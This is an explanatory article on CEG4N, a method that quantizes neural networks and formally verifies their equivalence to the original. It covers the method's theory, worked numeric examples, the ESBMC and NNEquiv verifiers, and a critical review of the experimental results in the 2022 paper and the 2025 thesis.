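# CEG4N: counterexample-guided quantization of neural networks with equivalence checking

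## Quantization, equivalence and what CEG4N promises

CEG4N, short for counterexample-guided neural network quantization refinement, is a method for making a neural network smaller while proving that the smaller network still behaves like the original on chosen regions of input. It shrinks the network by quantization, which replaces high-precision numbers with values from a small, evenly spaced set, so each number takes fewer bits to store. Engineers quantize networks to fit them into phones, sensors and embedded controllers, where memory and power are scarce. They then usually check that accuracy on test data has not dropped much. CEG4N adds a proof. A search program proposes a number of bits for each layer, and a verifier either proves the quantized network equivalent to the original or returns an input on which the two disagree. That input then becomes a constraint on the search.

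João Matos Júnior developed CEG4N with colleagues at the Federal University of Amazonas in Manaus and the University of Manchester. They introduced it in a workshop paper, *CEG4N* (Matos, Bessa and colleagues, 2022). An extended version, *Counterexample Guided Neural Network Quantization Refinement*, appeared in an IEEE journal on computer-aided circuit design in November 2023. The fullest account is Matos Júnior's doctoral thesis from Manaus, *An automated method for neural network quantization refinement* (2025), which sets out the theory at length and reports further experiments.

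Lucas Cordeiro, who supervised the thesis, is a professor of computer science at Manchester and a co-developer of ESBMC, a model checker for C programs that turns a program and a property into a logical formula. From 2021 to 2025 Cordeiro led EnnCore, a publicly funded British project on verifying neural networks, and UKRI's *EnnCore* grant record lists CEG4N among the project's software. In the abstract for the University of Manchester's *Inaugural Chair Lecture* (2025), Cordeiro justifies this line of work by saying that the trustworthiness of software and AI systems "remains a pressing concern" and that automated formal reasoning can help to secure it.

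In *EnnCore*, Manino, Carvalho and colleagues point out that a wrong classification can do severe damage when a network steers a car or supports a diagnosis. They add that most verification work studies the network as a mathematical object and so misses errors that arise in the implementation, such as disagreement between a network and its quantized version.

### How quantization changes a network

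CEG4N works mainly on ReLU networks. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers x by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of biases b, and replaces every negative result with zero. This last step is called the rectified linear unit (ReLU), and the layer's output is max(0, Wx + b). The final layer of a classifier gives one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's decision.

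To quantize a layer, one first fixes the bit width n, the number of bits for each stored number. The scale factor, the distance between neighbouring values that a quantized number can take, follows from it:

s = (β − α) / (2ⁿ − 1)

Here α and β are the ends of the range to cover. CEG4N uses symmetric quantization for weights, so β is the largest absolute weight and α = −β. (The 2022 paper prints α = β, which would make the scale factor zero. The thesis has the correct sign.) CEG4N then divides each weight by s, rounds the result to the nearest integer, clips it to the range from −2ⁿ⁻¹ to 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1, and multiplies it by s to return to a floating-point number.

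In an invented example, a layer has two weights, 1.0 and −0.35, and the range runs from −1 to 1.

| Bit width | Scale factor | Weight 1.0 | Weight −0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2/3 ≈ 0.667 | 1.5, rounds to 2, clips to 1, returns as 0.667 | −0.525, rounds to −1, returns as −0.667 |
| 3 | 2/7 ≈ 0.286 | 3.5, rounds to 4, clips to 3, returns as 0.857 | −1.225, rounds to −1, returns as −0.286 |

At 2 bits, two weights of very different size come back equal and opposite. At 3 bits they keep roughly their old proportion.

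Suppose these weights compute class A's score as 1.0·x₁ − 0.35·x₂, and class B's score is fixed at 0. For the input (0.5, 1), the original score is 0.15, so the decision is A. With the 3-bit weights, the score is 0.143 and the decision is still A. With the 2-bit weights, the score is −0.333 and the decision changes to B.

Rounding moves each weight by at most half the scale factor s. Matos Júnior shows that a layer's output before the ReLU therefore moves by at most s/2 times the sum of the absolute inputs. For the input (0.5, 1), that bound is 0.5 at 2 bits, and the actual shift is 0.483. At 3 bits the bound is 0.214, but the actual shift is only 0.007 because the two rounding errors offset each other. Such a bound can therefore be much too loose for a particular network, and it does not settle whether any decision changes. The 3-bit bound is larger than the original score of 0.15, so it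 does not rule out a flip, although none occurs at this input.

In the 2022 formulation, a layer's weights and biases share one scale factor, the larger of the two they would have separately. The inputs to each layer stay in floating point. CEG4N chooses a separate bit width for each layer because some layers tolerate coarse rounding better than others.

### What test accuracy misses

A network's accuracy stays the same if it loses some right answers and gains as many elsewhere. In *The Illusion of Equivalency*, Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) give an example with language models. A model and its quantized version both score 75%, but 15% of the questions have gone from right to wrong and another 15% from wrong to right. They also show that if both models have accuracy p, the share of questions that both get right can lie anywhere between 2p − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and p. At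 75% accuracy, that share could be as low as 50%.

Actual quantized networks show the effect on a smaller scale. Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, converted ResNet 50, a widely used image classifier, to 8-bit integers with standard software and compared its decisions with the original's on 7,854 images. Accuracy fell by 0.15 percentage points, a drop most teams would accept, but 4.07% of the decisions changed. The 8-bit network corrected 102 of the original's errors and introduced 114 new ones. The other hundred or so of the roughly 320 changed decisions must have gone from one wrong class to another, which does not affect accuracy. All 34 of Rane's strict full-precision conversions, across five models, reproduced every decision, so the conversion software did not cause the changes.

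*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) explains why losses and gains roughly balance on multiple-choice questions, even though a good network has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix, and there are more ways to be wrong than right. A model's correct answers tend to lead the runner-up by more than its incorrect answers do, so a small disturbance seldom changes them. Incorrect answers change more often, and with four options, a changed wrong answer has at least about a one-in-three chance of becoming right.

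Quantization can change the predictions of small networks too. *Characterizing and Understanding the Behavior of Quantized Models for Reliable Deployment* (2022) reports a case in which LeNet1, a small image classifier, kept exactly the same accuracy after quantization but classified six inputs differently from the original.

Counting changed decisions directly, as Rane does, avoids the cancellation but still covers only the inputs that someone has collected. Matos and colleagues also worry about malicious attacks, because an adversary can search for inputs on which a network does badly, and an average over ordinary data reveals little about them. They therefore replace the statistical measure with equivalence, a property that one can prove or refute for infinitely many inputs at once.

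### Three kinds of equivalence

Write f for the original network and f′ for the quantized one. Over a given set of inputs, the thesis distinguishes:

- **Strict equivalence:** f(x) = f′(x) for every x in the set.
- **Top-1 equivalence:** both networks give their highest score to the same class for every x in the set.
- **Norm-based equivalence:** ‖f(x) − f′(x)‖ ≤ ε for every x in the set, where ε is a tolerance fixed in advance and the bars measure distance between outputs, for instance as the largest difference in any one score.

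Strict equivalence implies the other two, but it is nearly useless for quantization, because rounding the weights almost always shifts the outputs a little. In the two-weight example, even the successful 3-bit version turns 0.15 into 0.143.

Neither of the looser kinds of equivalence implies the other. If the original network gives two classes the scores (0.51, 0.49) and the quantized network gives them (0.49, 0.51), no score has moved by more than 0.02, so the pair passes a norm-based test with ε = 0.05, but the decision has changed. If the scores instead go from (10, 0) to (6, 1), the decision is the same, but one score has moved by 4, so the pair fails the test. Norm-based equivalence does guarantee the same decision when the original network's winning score leads every other by more than 2ε, because shifting each score by up to ε then cannot change the winner.

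The choice of equivalence depends on how the output is used. If a system acts only on the winning class, top-1 equivalence is the natural requirement. If it uses the numbers themselves, as in a temperature forecast (an example from the thesis), the tolerance matters more. Norm-based equivalence also weakens over successive comparisons. If a second network is within ε of the first, and a third is within ε of the second, the first and third may be as much as 2ε apart.

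All three compare f′ only with f. Matos and colleagues state that they assume the original network is safe and use it as the reference. If the original misclassifies an input, a perfectly equivalent quantized network misclassifies it too.

### What the guarantee covers

Matos and colleagues write in the abstract of their 2022 paper that equivalence verification "guarantees that the network's output does not change after quantization". The abstract of the journal paper, *Counterexample Guided Neural Network Quantization Refinement*, uses "behavior" instead of "output" but is just as broad. A reader could fairly take either sentence to mean that no output changes for any possible input.

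The formal definition is narrower in two ways. Robust quantization, as the 2022 paper defines it, requires the original and quantized networks to assign the same class to an input, but their scores may differ. This must hold only for inputs in a set H, which the user chooses. The paper's general definition of top-1 equivalence covers the whole input space, but CEG4N does not have to meet that condition before it accepts a quantized network.

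In the thesis, the user defines the chosen set by picking sample inputs, called critical points, and a radius δ. The critical region around each point x_c contains every input x with ‖x − x_c‖ ≤ δ. In the code for ESBMC, this region becomes a box in which each input feature may vary by up to δ in either direction. CEG4N must find bit widths that are as low as possible while keeping the two networks equivalent throughout all the regions. A counterexample is any input in a critical region for which the networks fail the equivalence test.

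This is much stronger than checking the samples alone, since each region with δ above zero holds infinitely many inputs, but much weaker than a proof for all inputs. In the two-weight network, with (0.5, 1) as the sample and δ = 0.1, the input in the box least favourable to class A is the corner (0.4, 1.1). The original score there is 0.015 and the 3-bit score is 0.029. Both are positive, which proves that both networks choose A everywhere in the box. (Checking one corner is enough only because this network has no hidden layers; a deeper one needs a verifier.) The proof doesn't cover the input (0.34, 1), which lies outside the box. There the original score is −0.01 and the 3-bit score is 0.006, so the original network chooses B and the quantized network chooses A.

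This kind of guarantee is local. Some other methods for quantized networks give a global guarantee, which covers the network's entire input domain. Widening the regions brings a local guarantee closer to a global one, but makes the proof harder and sometimes impossible. With δ = 0.2, the box includes (0.34, 1), so CEG4N would have to reject the 3-bit version.

The regions can cover only a tiny share of the input space. In the 2022 experiments, Matos and colleagues used one sample for each output class, which gives three regions for a network that sorts irises into three species by four measurements. If each measurement ranged from 0 to 1 and δ were 0.05, each region would fill 0.1⁴, or one ten-thousandth, of the space. Volume is a crude measure of coverage, because most combinations of measurements don't occur in real flowers, but it shows how much the guarantee depends on the choice of samples.

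Matos Júnior states that choice as an assumption that the critical regions are "representative of the NN's essential behaviors". A second assumption is that the network behaves stably within each region. The first matters more, because without it a proof about a few boxes does not support a claim about the whole network, and the verifier cannot test it. Matos Júnior concedes in the thesis that this assumption requires a thorough understanding of both the application and the network, which "may not always be entirely achievable".

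Typical samples may be the wrong ones to pick. In Rane's experiments, where quantization preserved accuracy, the changed decisions clustered on inputs where the original network's top class had only a narrow lead. One 8-bit version of ResNet 50 changed 51 of 200 decisions on the images with the narrowest leads, against 10 of 200 on images drawn at random. Those networks are far larger than any that CEG4N has handled, so the figures may not carry over. But if small networks behave similarly, a proof is easiest to get around clear-cut examples of each class, where quantization was least likely to change a decision anyway. Samples close to the boundary between two classes would be a harder test, but the second assumption starts to fail there, since the original network may itself change its decision inside the region.

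## How the search and the verifier work together

For a network with L layers, CEG4N looks for bit widths n₁, …, n_L that solve the following problem:

minimize n₁ + n₂ + … + n_L

subject to two conditions: the quantized network is equivalent to the original throughout the critical regions, and every bit width lies between a fixed minimum and maximum. Matos and colleagues allow 2 to 52 bits, and Matos Júnior lowers the maximum to 32. Two is the smallest width at which the quantization formulas work.

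This sum is only a rough measure of memory, because it counts every layer equally. A network with 784 inputs, ten hidden nodes and ten outputs has 7,840 weights in its first layer and 100 in its second. The bit widths (3, 6) and (6, 3) have the same sum, but the weights take 24,120 bits with the first and 47,340 with the second. Matos Júnior describes two other objectives, one that accounts for the number of neurons in each layer and one that balances bit widths against accuracy.

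Extra bits do not always help a quantized network match the original. The two-weight network from the previous section, for example, has weights 1.0 and −0.35. On the input (0.4, 1.0), its original score is 0.05 and its 3-bit score is 0.057, so both versions choose class A. At 4 bits the weights become 0.933 and −0.4, the score is −0.027, and the decision changes to B. A finer grid can fit a particular pair of weights worse than a coarser one. CEG4N therefore has to search among combinations of bit widths, rather than start at 2 bits and add more until the networks agree. With 31 possible widths per layer, there are 961 combinations for two layers and about 27.5 billion for seven.

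CEG4N divides the work between the search and the verifier because proving equivalence for every candidate would take too long. The search tests candidates only on a short list of stored points, running both networks on each point and comparing the outputs. The verifier examines whole regions, but only for the one candidate that the search selects. In the thesis's experiments, the search examines up to 50,000 candidates per round, and the verifier may spend up to 20 minutes on a proof. At those limits, verifying every candidate in a round would take almost two years.

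The loop comes from program synthesis, where researchers call it counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. A synthesizer writes a program that is correct on a few test inputs, a verifier looks for an input on which the program fails, and that input is added to the tests. CEG4N uses the same loop to find a list of bit widths instead of a program. Matos Júnior cites a 2004 paper by Stursberg and colleagues for the idea of feeding verification results back into the optimization.

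### One run, step by step

The user supplies a trained network, a radius δ, a kind of equivalence and some sample inputs. The samples are both the first stored points and the centres of the critical regions. For the two-weight network, with the sample (0.5, 0.4) and δ = 0.1, the critical region is a box in which x₁ runs from 0.4 to 0.6 and x₂ from 0.3 to 0.5.

The search uses NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm for problems with several objectives. It keeps a population of candidates, each a list of bit widths, and makes new ones by combining and randomly altering the better candidates. It favours low bit widths among candidates that pass at every stored point. The example has one layer and one stored point. The 2-bit network passes at that point, with a score of 0.067 against the original's 0.36, and no smaller width is allowed, so the search proposes 2 bits.

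CEG4N next translates the original network and the candidate into C code if the verifier is ESBMC, or into ONNX, a standard format for neural networks, if it is NNEquiv. The two C programs do the same double-precision arithmetic and differ only in their weights and biases. The verifier then searches the box for an input that the two networks classify differently, and it can return (0.4, 0.5).

| Input | Original score | 2-bit score | 3-bit score |
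|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.4), the sample | 0.360 | 0.067 | 0.314 |
| (0.4, 0.5), the counterexample | 0.225 | −0.067 | 0.200 |
| (0.34, 1.0), outside the box | −0.010 | −0.440 | 0.006 |

CEG4N adds (0.4, 0.5) to the stored points and searches again. Two bits are no longer enough, so the search returns 3. This time the verifier finds no counterexample, because the original and 3-bit scores are both lowest at the corner (0.4, 0.5) and both are still positive there. The 3-bit network therefore provably agrees with the original everywhere in the box. The two still disagree at (0.34, 1.0), the point outside the box from the previous section.

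Random testing would have worked almost as well in this small case, because the 2-bit network fails on an eighth of the box. A verifier is more useful when the failures occupy a region so small that random samples are likely to miss it, and only a verifier can show that no failures remain.

Before CEG4N stores a counterexample, it runs both networks on that input to confirm that they disagree, because verifiers sometimes return false counterexamples. Storing a false one would not rule out the candidate, which already agrees with the original network on that input, so the search could propose it again.

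A false counterexample neither proves nor disproves equivalence, so if the verifier returns nothing else, the region remains undecided. Matos Júnior says that only confirmed counterexamples influence later rounds and that the loop continues until there are no new ones, but does not explain what happens to a candidate whose only counterexamples were false. Accepting that candidate would mean declaring success without proving equivalence.

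### How each verifier reasons

ESBMC uses bounded model checking. Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026) explain in *ESBMC* that the tool unrolls a program for a limited number of steps, negates the property to be proved and passes the resulting formula to a solver. Any values that satisfy the formula are a counterexample. Since a feed-forward network performs a fixed number of operations, ESBMC can unroll it completely within the step limit.

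For the 2-bit candidate in the example, the formula amounts to this:

0.4 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.6, 0.3 ≤ x₂ ≤ 0.5, x₁ − 0.35x₂ > 0, and 0.667x₁ − 0.667x₂ ≤ 0

The input (0.4, 0.5) satisfies all four conditions. With the 3-bit weights, the last condition becomes 0.857x₁ − 0.286x₂ ≤ 0, and no input satisfies all four. The opposite disagreement, with the original choosing B, cannot occur in this box. In the C code, the solver can choose the input values, an "assume" statement confines them to the box, and an "assert" statement requires the two networks' results to match.

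ESBMC also models how a computer rounds floating-point numbers, which makes its proofs precise but means they require a lot of computation. According to Dantas and colleagues, translating a single 64-bit addition into propositional logic produces thousands of clauses. Solvers with built-in rules for floating-point numbers need much smaller formulas. Even so, the first layer of the 784-input network above needs 7,840 multiplications, and an equivalence check has to include two such networks.

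NNEquiv uses a geometric approach that *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues, 2021) extended from one network to two. A ReLU node either passes its input on or outputs zero, and both operations are linear. If a node's input can be positive or negative within the region being checked, NNEquiv splits the region where that input is zero. It passes the region through the original network and then through the quantized one, after which both networks are linear on every remaining piece.

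Comparing two linear functions on such a piece is a standard optimization problem. For norm-based equivalence, NNEquiv calculates the largest difference between the outputs and compares it with ε. For top-1 equivalence, it takes the part of each piece where the original network gives a particular class the highest score and checks whether any other class can score higher in the quantized network.

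The number of pieces can double at every ReLU node. To limit the splitting, NNEquiv first encloses some nodes' possible outputs in a simpler, slightly larger shape, and splits only if the proof fails with that shape. Together with other improvements, this cut the total time on nine test problems from 54,390 seconds to 1,553. Such improvements are unlikely to remove the difficulty altogether, because Teuber and colleagues proved that checking norm-based equivalence is coNP-complete, and no known method for coNP-complete problems avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

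NNEquiv may also be poorly suited to quantization. When two networks have nearly the same weights, their nodes cut the region along nearly the same lines, leaving very thin pieces between them. This adds work and can make the optimization solver unreliable. In one case, it returned drastically different answers to the same problem. Teuber and colleagues therefore recommend other tools for weights shortened from 32 to 16 bits. Their warning applies less clearly to CEG4N's coarser quantization. In their tests, shortening the weights changed them by about 0.00009 on average, whereas 3-bit rounding can change a weight in the example by up to 0.14.

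Both ESBMC and NNEquiv can give wrong answers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that software verifiers, which include ESBMC, struggle with neural network code and sometimes give incorrect results. It also describes a considerable gap in scale between them and network verifiers that assume infinitely precise numbers. NNEquiv makes the same assumption, so its proof can miss a decision that floating-point rounding changes when two scores are almost tied. CEG4N filters out false counterexamples but has no similar check for false proofs.

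### How a run ends

Matos Júnior distinguishes four outcomes:

- **Successful quantization:** the verifier accepts a candidate.
- **Timeout:** the verifier reaches its time limit. The candidate may still be equivalent to the original.
- **Quantization failure:** the search finds no bit widths that pass at all the stored points.
- **Verification failure:** the verifier stops because of an error, such as a software crash.

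The time limit for each proof was 20 minutes in the thesis's experiments, although the chapter that describes the method gives 25.

Matos Júnior warns that the loop might never end if new counterexamples keep appearing. In principle it must end, because the number of bit-width combinations is finite and each confirmed counterexample permanently rules out at least the candidate that failed on it. But with billions of combinations, a practical run needs a time limit.

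Matos and colleagues assume that some combination of bit widths within the allowed range gives the same classes as the original network on all the chosen inputs, since quantization at the maximum width introduces very little error. But if the verifier refutes even the candidate with the maximum width in every layer, CEG4N stops and reports failure.

The assumption is reasonable when the original network chooses one class throughout each region by a clear margin. It can fail if the boundary between two classes runs through a region. In the two-weight network, the original switches class where x₁ = 0.35x₂. At 32 bits, the quantized network switches where x₁ is about 0.35000000026x₂. The two networks give different classes to inputs between these lines, so a region that crosses the lines fails the test even though the gap is less than a billionth wide. More bits would usually shrink the gap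 without closing it.

A successful run does not guarantee the fewest bits, because the genetic algorithm examines only some combinations of bit widths and can miss the best one. For the same reason, a quantization failure does not prove that no suitable bit widths exist. Every stored point lies in a critical region, so any network that is equivalent throughout the regions also passes at the stored points. If the search always found the best combination for those points, the first candidate to pass verification would therefore have the lowest possible sum of bit widths.

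Matos and colleagues tested how many generations the search needs by running it 100 times at each of several settings, with a population of five. For two-layer networks, it found the best solution in 30% of runs after 50 generations and in all of them after 200. For seven-layer networks, it never did so in 50 generations but always did in 750. They settled on 110 generations per layer.

The thesis's experiments use a much larger search, with a population of 50 and 1,000 generations. Matos Júnior chose these settings by running the search with no stored points and checking that it returned 2 bits for every layer. That is the easiest version of the problem because nothing rules out the smallest widths, so success there is little evidence that the search works with many counterexamples to satisfy. The smallest networks don't need a heuristic, since three layers allow only 29,791 combinations.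 That is fewer than the 50,000 candidates in the search's budget, so CEG4N could try them all and be sure of finding the best.

### Does the proof apply to the deployed network?

The verifiers check the dequantized network, in which CEG4N has converted the integers that a device would store back to floating-point numbers. Verification tools handle this form more easily, but a proof about it is useful only if the deployed network behaves the same way.

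Matos Júnior defends the substitution with an argument about distances. Write f for the original network, f′ for the integer network and f″ for the dequantized one. To show that f and f′ differ by at most ε, it is enough to show two things:

‖f(x) − f″(x)‖ ≤ ε − α and ‖f′(x) − f″(x)‖ ≤ α

The verifier is meant to prove the first inequality. For the second, the thesis uses its half-step lemma, which gave the s/2 bound in the previous section, and adds up the effects layer by layer to get α.

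The logic of the two inequalities is sound, but the argument requires a bound on the distance between f″ and f′. The lemma compares the original weights with the dequantized ones, so it instead bounds the distance between f and f″, which the verifier already checks.

Using the lemma's bound as α also makes the first inequality impossible to satisfy at low bit widths. At 3 bits in the example, s/2 is 0.143 and the inputs at the sample add up to 0.9, so the bound is about 0.13. Over the whole box it rises to 0.157. The thesis sets ε to 0.05 in its experiments and doesn't mention subtracting α. If α were subtracted here, ε − α would be negative and even an exact copy of the original would fail. Matos Júnior describes the bound as "typically many orders of magnitude smaller" than the usual tolerances. That would be true at 16 bits, where the bound at the sample is about 0.00001, but over this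 box it falls below 0.05 only at 5 bits or more.

If CEG4N quantizes only the weights and biases, as in the 2022 formulation, the argument is unnecessary. The 3-bit network stores the integers 3 and −1 with a scale factor of 2/7. At (0.4, 0.5), the device can calculate 3 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.7 and multiply by 2/7 to get 0.2. The dequantized network multiplies the weights by 2/7 first and gets the same answer. Apart from tiny floating-point errors, f′ and f″ are the same function, so α is zero and a proof about one applies to the other.

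The thesis also describes quantizing activations, the numbers passed from one layer to the next. The deployed network then also rounds during the calculation, and the half-step lemma does not cover this rounding. Suppose an earlier layer passes the values (0.35, 0.95) to the two-weight layer. The score is 0.018 with the original weights and 0.029 with the dequantized 3-bit weights, so the decision is A in both cases. If the device also rounds the activations to 3 bits over a range from 0 to 1, they become 0.286 and 1.0, the score falls to −0.041, and the decision changes to B.

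Matos Júnior also argues that quantizing f″ again reproduces f′ exactly. This shows that the conversion preserves the stored weights, but not that the two networks compute the same outputs. The thesis's C programs, like those of 2022, differ only in their weights and biases, so they omit activation rounding. For a network that rounds activations, a successful run therefore proves only that the original matches f″, not f′.

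A correct α for such a network would have to include the rounding error of the activations in every layer and its effect on later layers. Even then, the argument would cover only norm-based equivalence. Top-1 equivalence has no tolerance to subtract α from, so it would also require proof that the top class's score in f″ exceeds every other class's score by more than 2α.

Writing the rounding steps into the C code would let ESBMC check them directly, but would make the proof harder. NNEquiv could not check them in its present form, because rounding turns each linear piece into a step function. Verifiers that model integer arithmetic directly avoid the substitution.

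## What the experiments found

Matos and colleagues first tested CEG4N in 2022 on ten small networks, with ESBMC as the only verifier. Three classify irises by species from four measurements or wheat grains by variety from seven (the Seeds dataset). Two recognize handwritten digits from the 784 pixels of an image in MNIST, a standard dataset. The other five come from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They use five readings, such as the speed of a nearby aircraft, to output advice on whether to turn and how sharply. The researchers defined the critical regions using one sample per output class.

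| Networks | Inputs free to vary | Runs completed | Bits per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (1) | all 4 | 1 of 1 | 4, 3 |
| Seeds (2) | all 7 | 2 of 2 | 4, 3 and 4, 2 |
| ACAS Xu (5) | all 5 | 5 of 5 | between 5 and 14 |
| MNIST (2) | 5 of 784 | 2 of 2 | 4, 3 and 3, 3 |
| MNIST (2) | 10 of 784 | 2 of 2 | 4, 3 and 3, 3 |
| MNIST (2) | all 784 | 0 of 2 | none proved |

In all 12 completed runs, the verifier accepted the first candidate, so each run ended after one iteration without producing a counterexample. The 2022 results show that a search followed by a proof can work on small networks, but they don't show how well the method refines a candidate using counterexamples.

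The MNIST runs finished only when Matos and colleagues let 5 or 10 randomly chosen pixels vary and held the rest fixed. The resulting proofs cover only images that differ from a sample in those pixels, so they exclude most real variation in handwriting. Even these runs took hours, compared with a few minutes for the other networks.

The paper's summary of its success rate doesn't match its table. Matos and colleagues write that CEG4N could quantize only 80% of the networks, but the table shows that 12 of 14 runs completed, which is 86%. The 80% may count networks instead of runs, since eight of the ten networks finished with all their inputs free. The text also mentions four timeouts where the table has two, and it describes a second Iris network that has no row. One online version of the abstract includes the 80% figure, but the published abstract omits it and says that the technique "successfully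 quantizes the networks in our evaluation".

### The larger experiments in the thesis

Matos Júnior tested 27 networks at three region sizes with both verifiers, for a total of 81 runs per verifier. For the classifiers, the radius δ was 0.01, 0.03 or 0.05. The new networks include two for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

| Networks | Runs per verifier | Successes with ESBMC | Successes with NNEquiv |
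|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (3) | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| Seeds (4) | 12 | 9 | 12 |
| MNIST (9) | 27 | 0 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 (2) | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu (9) | 27 | 0 | 3 |
| **Total (27)** | **81** | **17** | **33** |

Most of the other runs, 55 with ESBMC and 30 with NNEquiv, hit the 20-minute limit on a proof. The search found no acceptable bit widths in 9 ESBMC runs and 12 NNEquiv runs, and software errors stopped another 6 NNEquiv runs. On CIFAR-10, ESBMC timed out every time, while NNEquiv crashed in four runs and had no candidate to check in the other two.

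The largest network ESBMC handled was an Iris network with 330 weights. It timed out at every region size on a digit network with 740 weights, whose input images were shrunk to 64 pixels. NNEquiv handled a digit network with 39,700 weights because its work depends more on the number of ReLU nodes than on the number of weights, and that network has only 50 ReLU nodes. It timed out on all the MNIST networks with 512 or more ReLU nodes.

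Matos Júnior calls this size limit CEG4N's main weakness. He argues that longer time limits would help only with networks about as large as those tested, and that larger ones need better verifiers. He also acknowledges in the thesis that the experiments cover only ReLU networks with few layers and don't test how quantization affects resistance to adversarial attacks.

Unlike the 2022 study, these experiments tested the loop, since 30 of the 50 successful runs took more than one iteration. A digit network with 784 inputs and ten hidden nodes, checked by NNEquiv, illustrates the drawbacks a wider guarantee can have. Its original accuracy was 90.26%. The last column compares the storage for its weights with that of a 32-bit version, calculated from the layer sizes.

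| δ | Iterations | Counterexamples | Bits per layer | Accuracy | Weight storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0 | 3, 4 | 89.17% | 9% |
| 0.03 | 2 | 2 | 3, 6 | 89.94% | 9% |
| 0.05 | 7 | 9 | 17, 21 | 90.26% | 53% |

Going from 0.01 to 0.03 barely reduced the saving from quantization, because the extra bits went to the small second layer. Going to 0.05 eliminated about half of the saving that quantization could have brought.

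### Why the ACAS Xu results reversed

In the 2022 paper, CEG4N with ESBMC completed all five ACAS Xu runs. In Matos Júnior's thesis, it completed none of 27. Nineteen timed out, and in the other eight the search found no acceptable bit widths. The thesis used a stricter test, norm-based equivalence with a tolerance of 0.05, whereas the 2022 paper required only that the quantized network give the same advice as the original. The thesis set the radius of the input regions, δ, to 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5. The 2022 paper gives no radius for its ACAS Xu regions.

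Larger regions probably explain most of the timeouts. In the thesis, ESBMC could not finish a 740-weight network in 20 minutes even at δ = 0.01. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights. It has fewer inputs, which helps, but a proof within minutes still suggests that the 2022 regions were tiny. At a radius of zero, the proof would only have to check a single input.

The stricter test could also have caused the eight search failures, since the search applies it at every stored point. All eight failures came in the first iteration, when the only stored points were the samples. The search could use up to 32 bits per layer, and rounding at that width should move the scores by far less than 0.05. Suitable bit widths almost certainly existed, so the fault more likely lies in the search or its implementation. Matos Júnior instead suggests that some of these networks are highly sensitive to quantization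 and that a larger tolerance would help, but this seems inconsistent with the tables.

The runs with NNEquiv support the same conclusion. For one network, the search failed at δ = 0.1 and 0.3 but found a candidate at 0.5, which NNEquiv accepted. The radius δ does not affect the first search, so either the samples changed between runs or the search missed a solution twice.

### Where the two verifiers disagree

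The clearest case of refinement is iris_4x2, an Iris network with two hidden layers of four nodes. At radius δ = 0.01 and 0.03, ESBMC accepted the first candidate, with 3 bits in every layer. At δ = 0.05, ESBMC found ten counterexamples, and CEG4N needed 11 iterations to reach a network that passed, with 12, 10 and 10 bits in its layers. At the same radius, NNEquiv accepted a network with 4, 2 and 3 bits after two counterexamples.

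If both runs used the same regions, these results conflict, because the 4, 2, 3 network should also pass at ESBMC's ten counterexamples. The search should then have selected that network, which has 9 bits in total, over one with 32 bits.

Genetic algorithms can miss solutions, so the search may have overlooked the smaller one, but its budget for three layers exceeded the number of possible combinations. The same pattern appears on the Seeds networks, which have only two layers and therefore far fewer combinations. On one of them, at δ = 0.03, the run with ESBMC ended at 12 bits for each layer, while the run with NNEquiv ended at 4 and 3 bits. A search with that budget is unlikely to have missed the smaller solution.

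Both verifiers succeeded in 16 settings. They ended with identical bit widths in eight of these. ESBMC's run needed more bits in seven, by as many as 23 in total, and NNEquiv's run needed one more bit in the remaining setting. Different samples could also produce different answers, since Matos Júnior drew them at random and does not state whether both verifiers received the same ones. But chance differences should favour each verifier about equally often, and these mostly favoured NNEquiv.

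The conflict is sharper on the larger network, iris_15x2. In five of its six runs, including NNEquiv's at δ = 0.05, the verifier accepted the search's first candidate, which had 2, 2 and 3 bits. In the sixth, at the same radius, ESBMC found seven counterexamples and the search then failed. That run probably began with the same candidate. If it did, and if the samples were the same, ESBMC found a counterexample for a network that NNEquiv had accepted.

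Matos Júnior's explanation is that ESBMC can find counterexamples that NNEquiv cannot. The thesis describes this as a difference in performance, but a verifier that misses real counterexamples can also produce false proofs of equivalence. CEG4N confirms every counterexample before storing it, so ESBMC's refutations are hard to dispute, except perhaps where two scores are almost tied.

CEG4N could wrongly accept a candidate if NNEquiv's optimization solver becomes unreliable on very thin pieces of a region, as Teuber and colleagues warned it can. It might also do so when all the counterexamples against the candidate turn out to be false. Matos Júnior reports that NNEquiv produces many false counterexamples, and one successful run with NNEquiv, on iris_10x2, is listed with two iterations but no confirmed counterexample.

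The question matters for the main success rates because ESBMC did not confirm 17 of NNEquiv's 33 successes. Running the 4, 2, 3 network on ESBMC's ten stored counterexamples would largely settle it and would take less than a second. Matos Júnior reports no such test, though the thesis links to public archives of its code and results. The earlier software archive, *Counter-Example Guided Neural Network Quantization Refinement (CEG4N)* (2022), is unlikely to help because it accompanies a study that used only ESBMC.

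### Accuracy compared with GPFQ

To judge the quality of CEG4N's networks, Matos and colleagues compared them with those of GPFQ, or greedy path-following quantization. GPFQ works through a network one neuron at a time and chooses rounded weights that keep each neuron's output on sample data close to the original. It aims at low error and offers no proof of equivalence. The 2022 accuracies, as Matos and colleagues report them, were:

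| Network | Original | CEG4N | GPFQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| iris_3 | 93.33% | 83.33% | 23.33% |
| seeds_2 | 88.09% | 85.71% | 64.28% |
| seeds_15 | 90.04% | 85.71% | 40.47% |
| mnist_10 | 91.98% | 86.70% | 91.29% |
| mnist_25 | 93.68% | 92.57% | 92.59% |

CEG4N did far better on the smallest networks, and GPFQ did better on MNIST. The thesis repeats the comparison with a similar result. On MNIST, GPFQ was more accurate in six of ten cases. Matos Júnior calls GPFQ's advantage there small, but it exceeded 5 percentage points on two networks. GPFQ was also more accurate on iris_15x2, at 93.33% against CEG4N's 86.67%.

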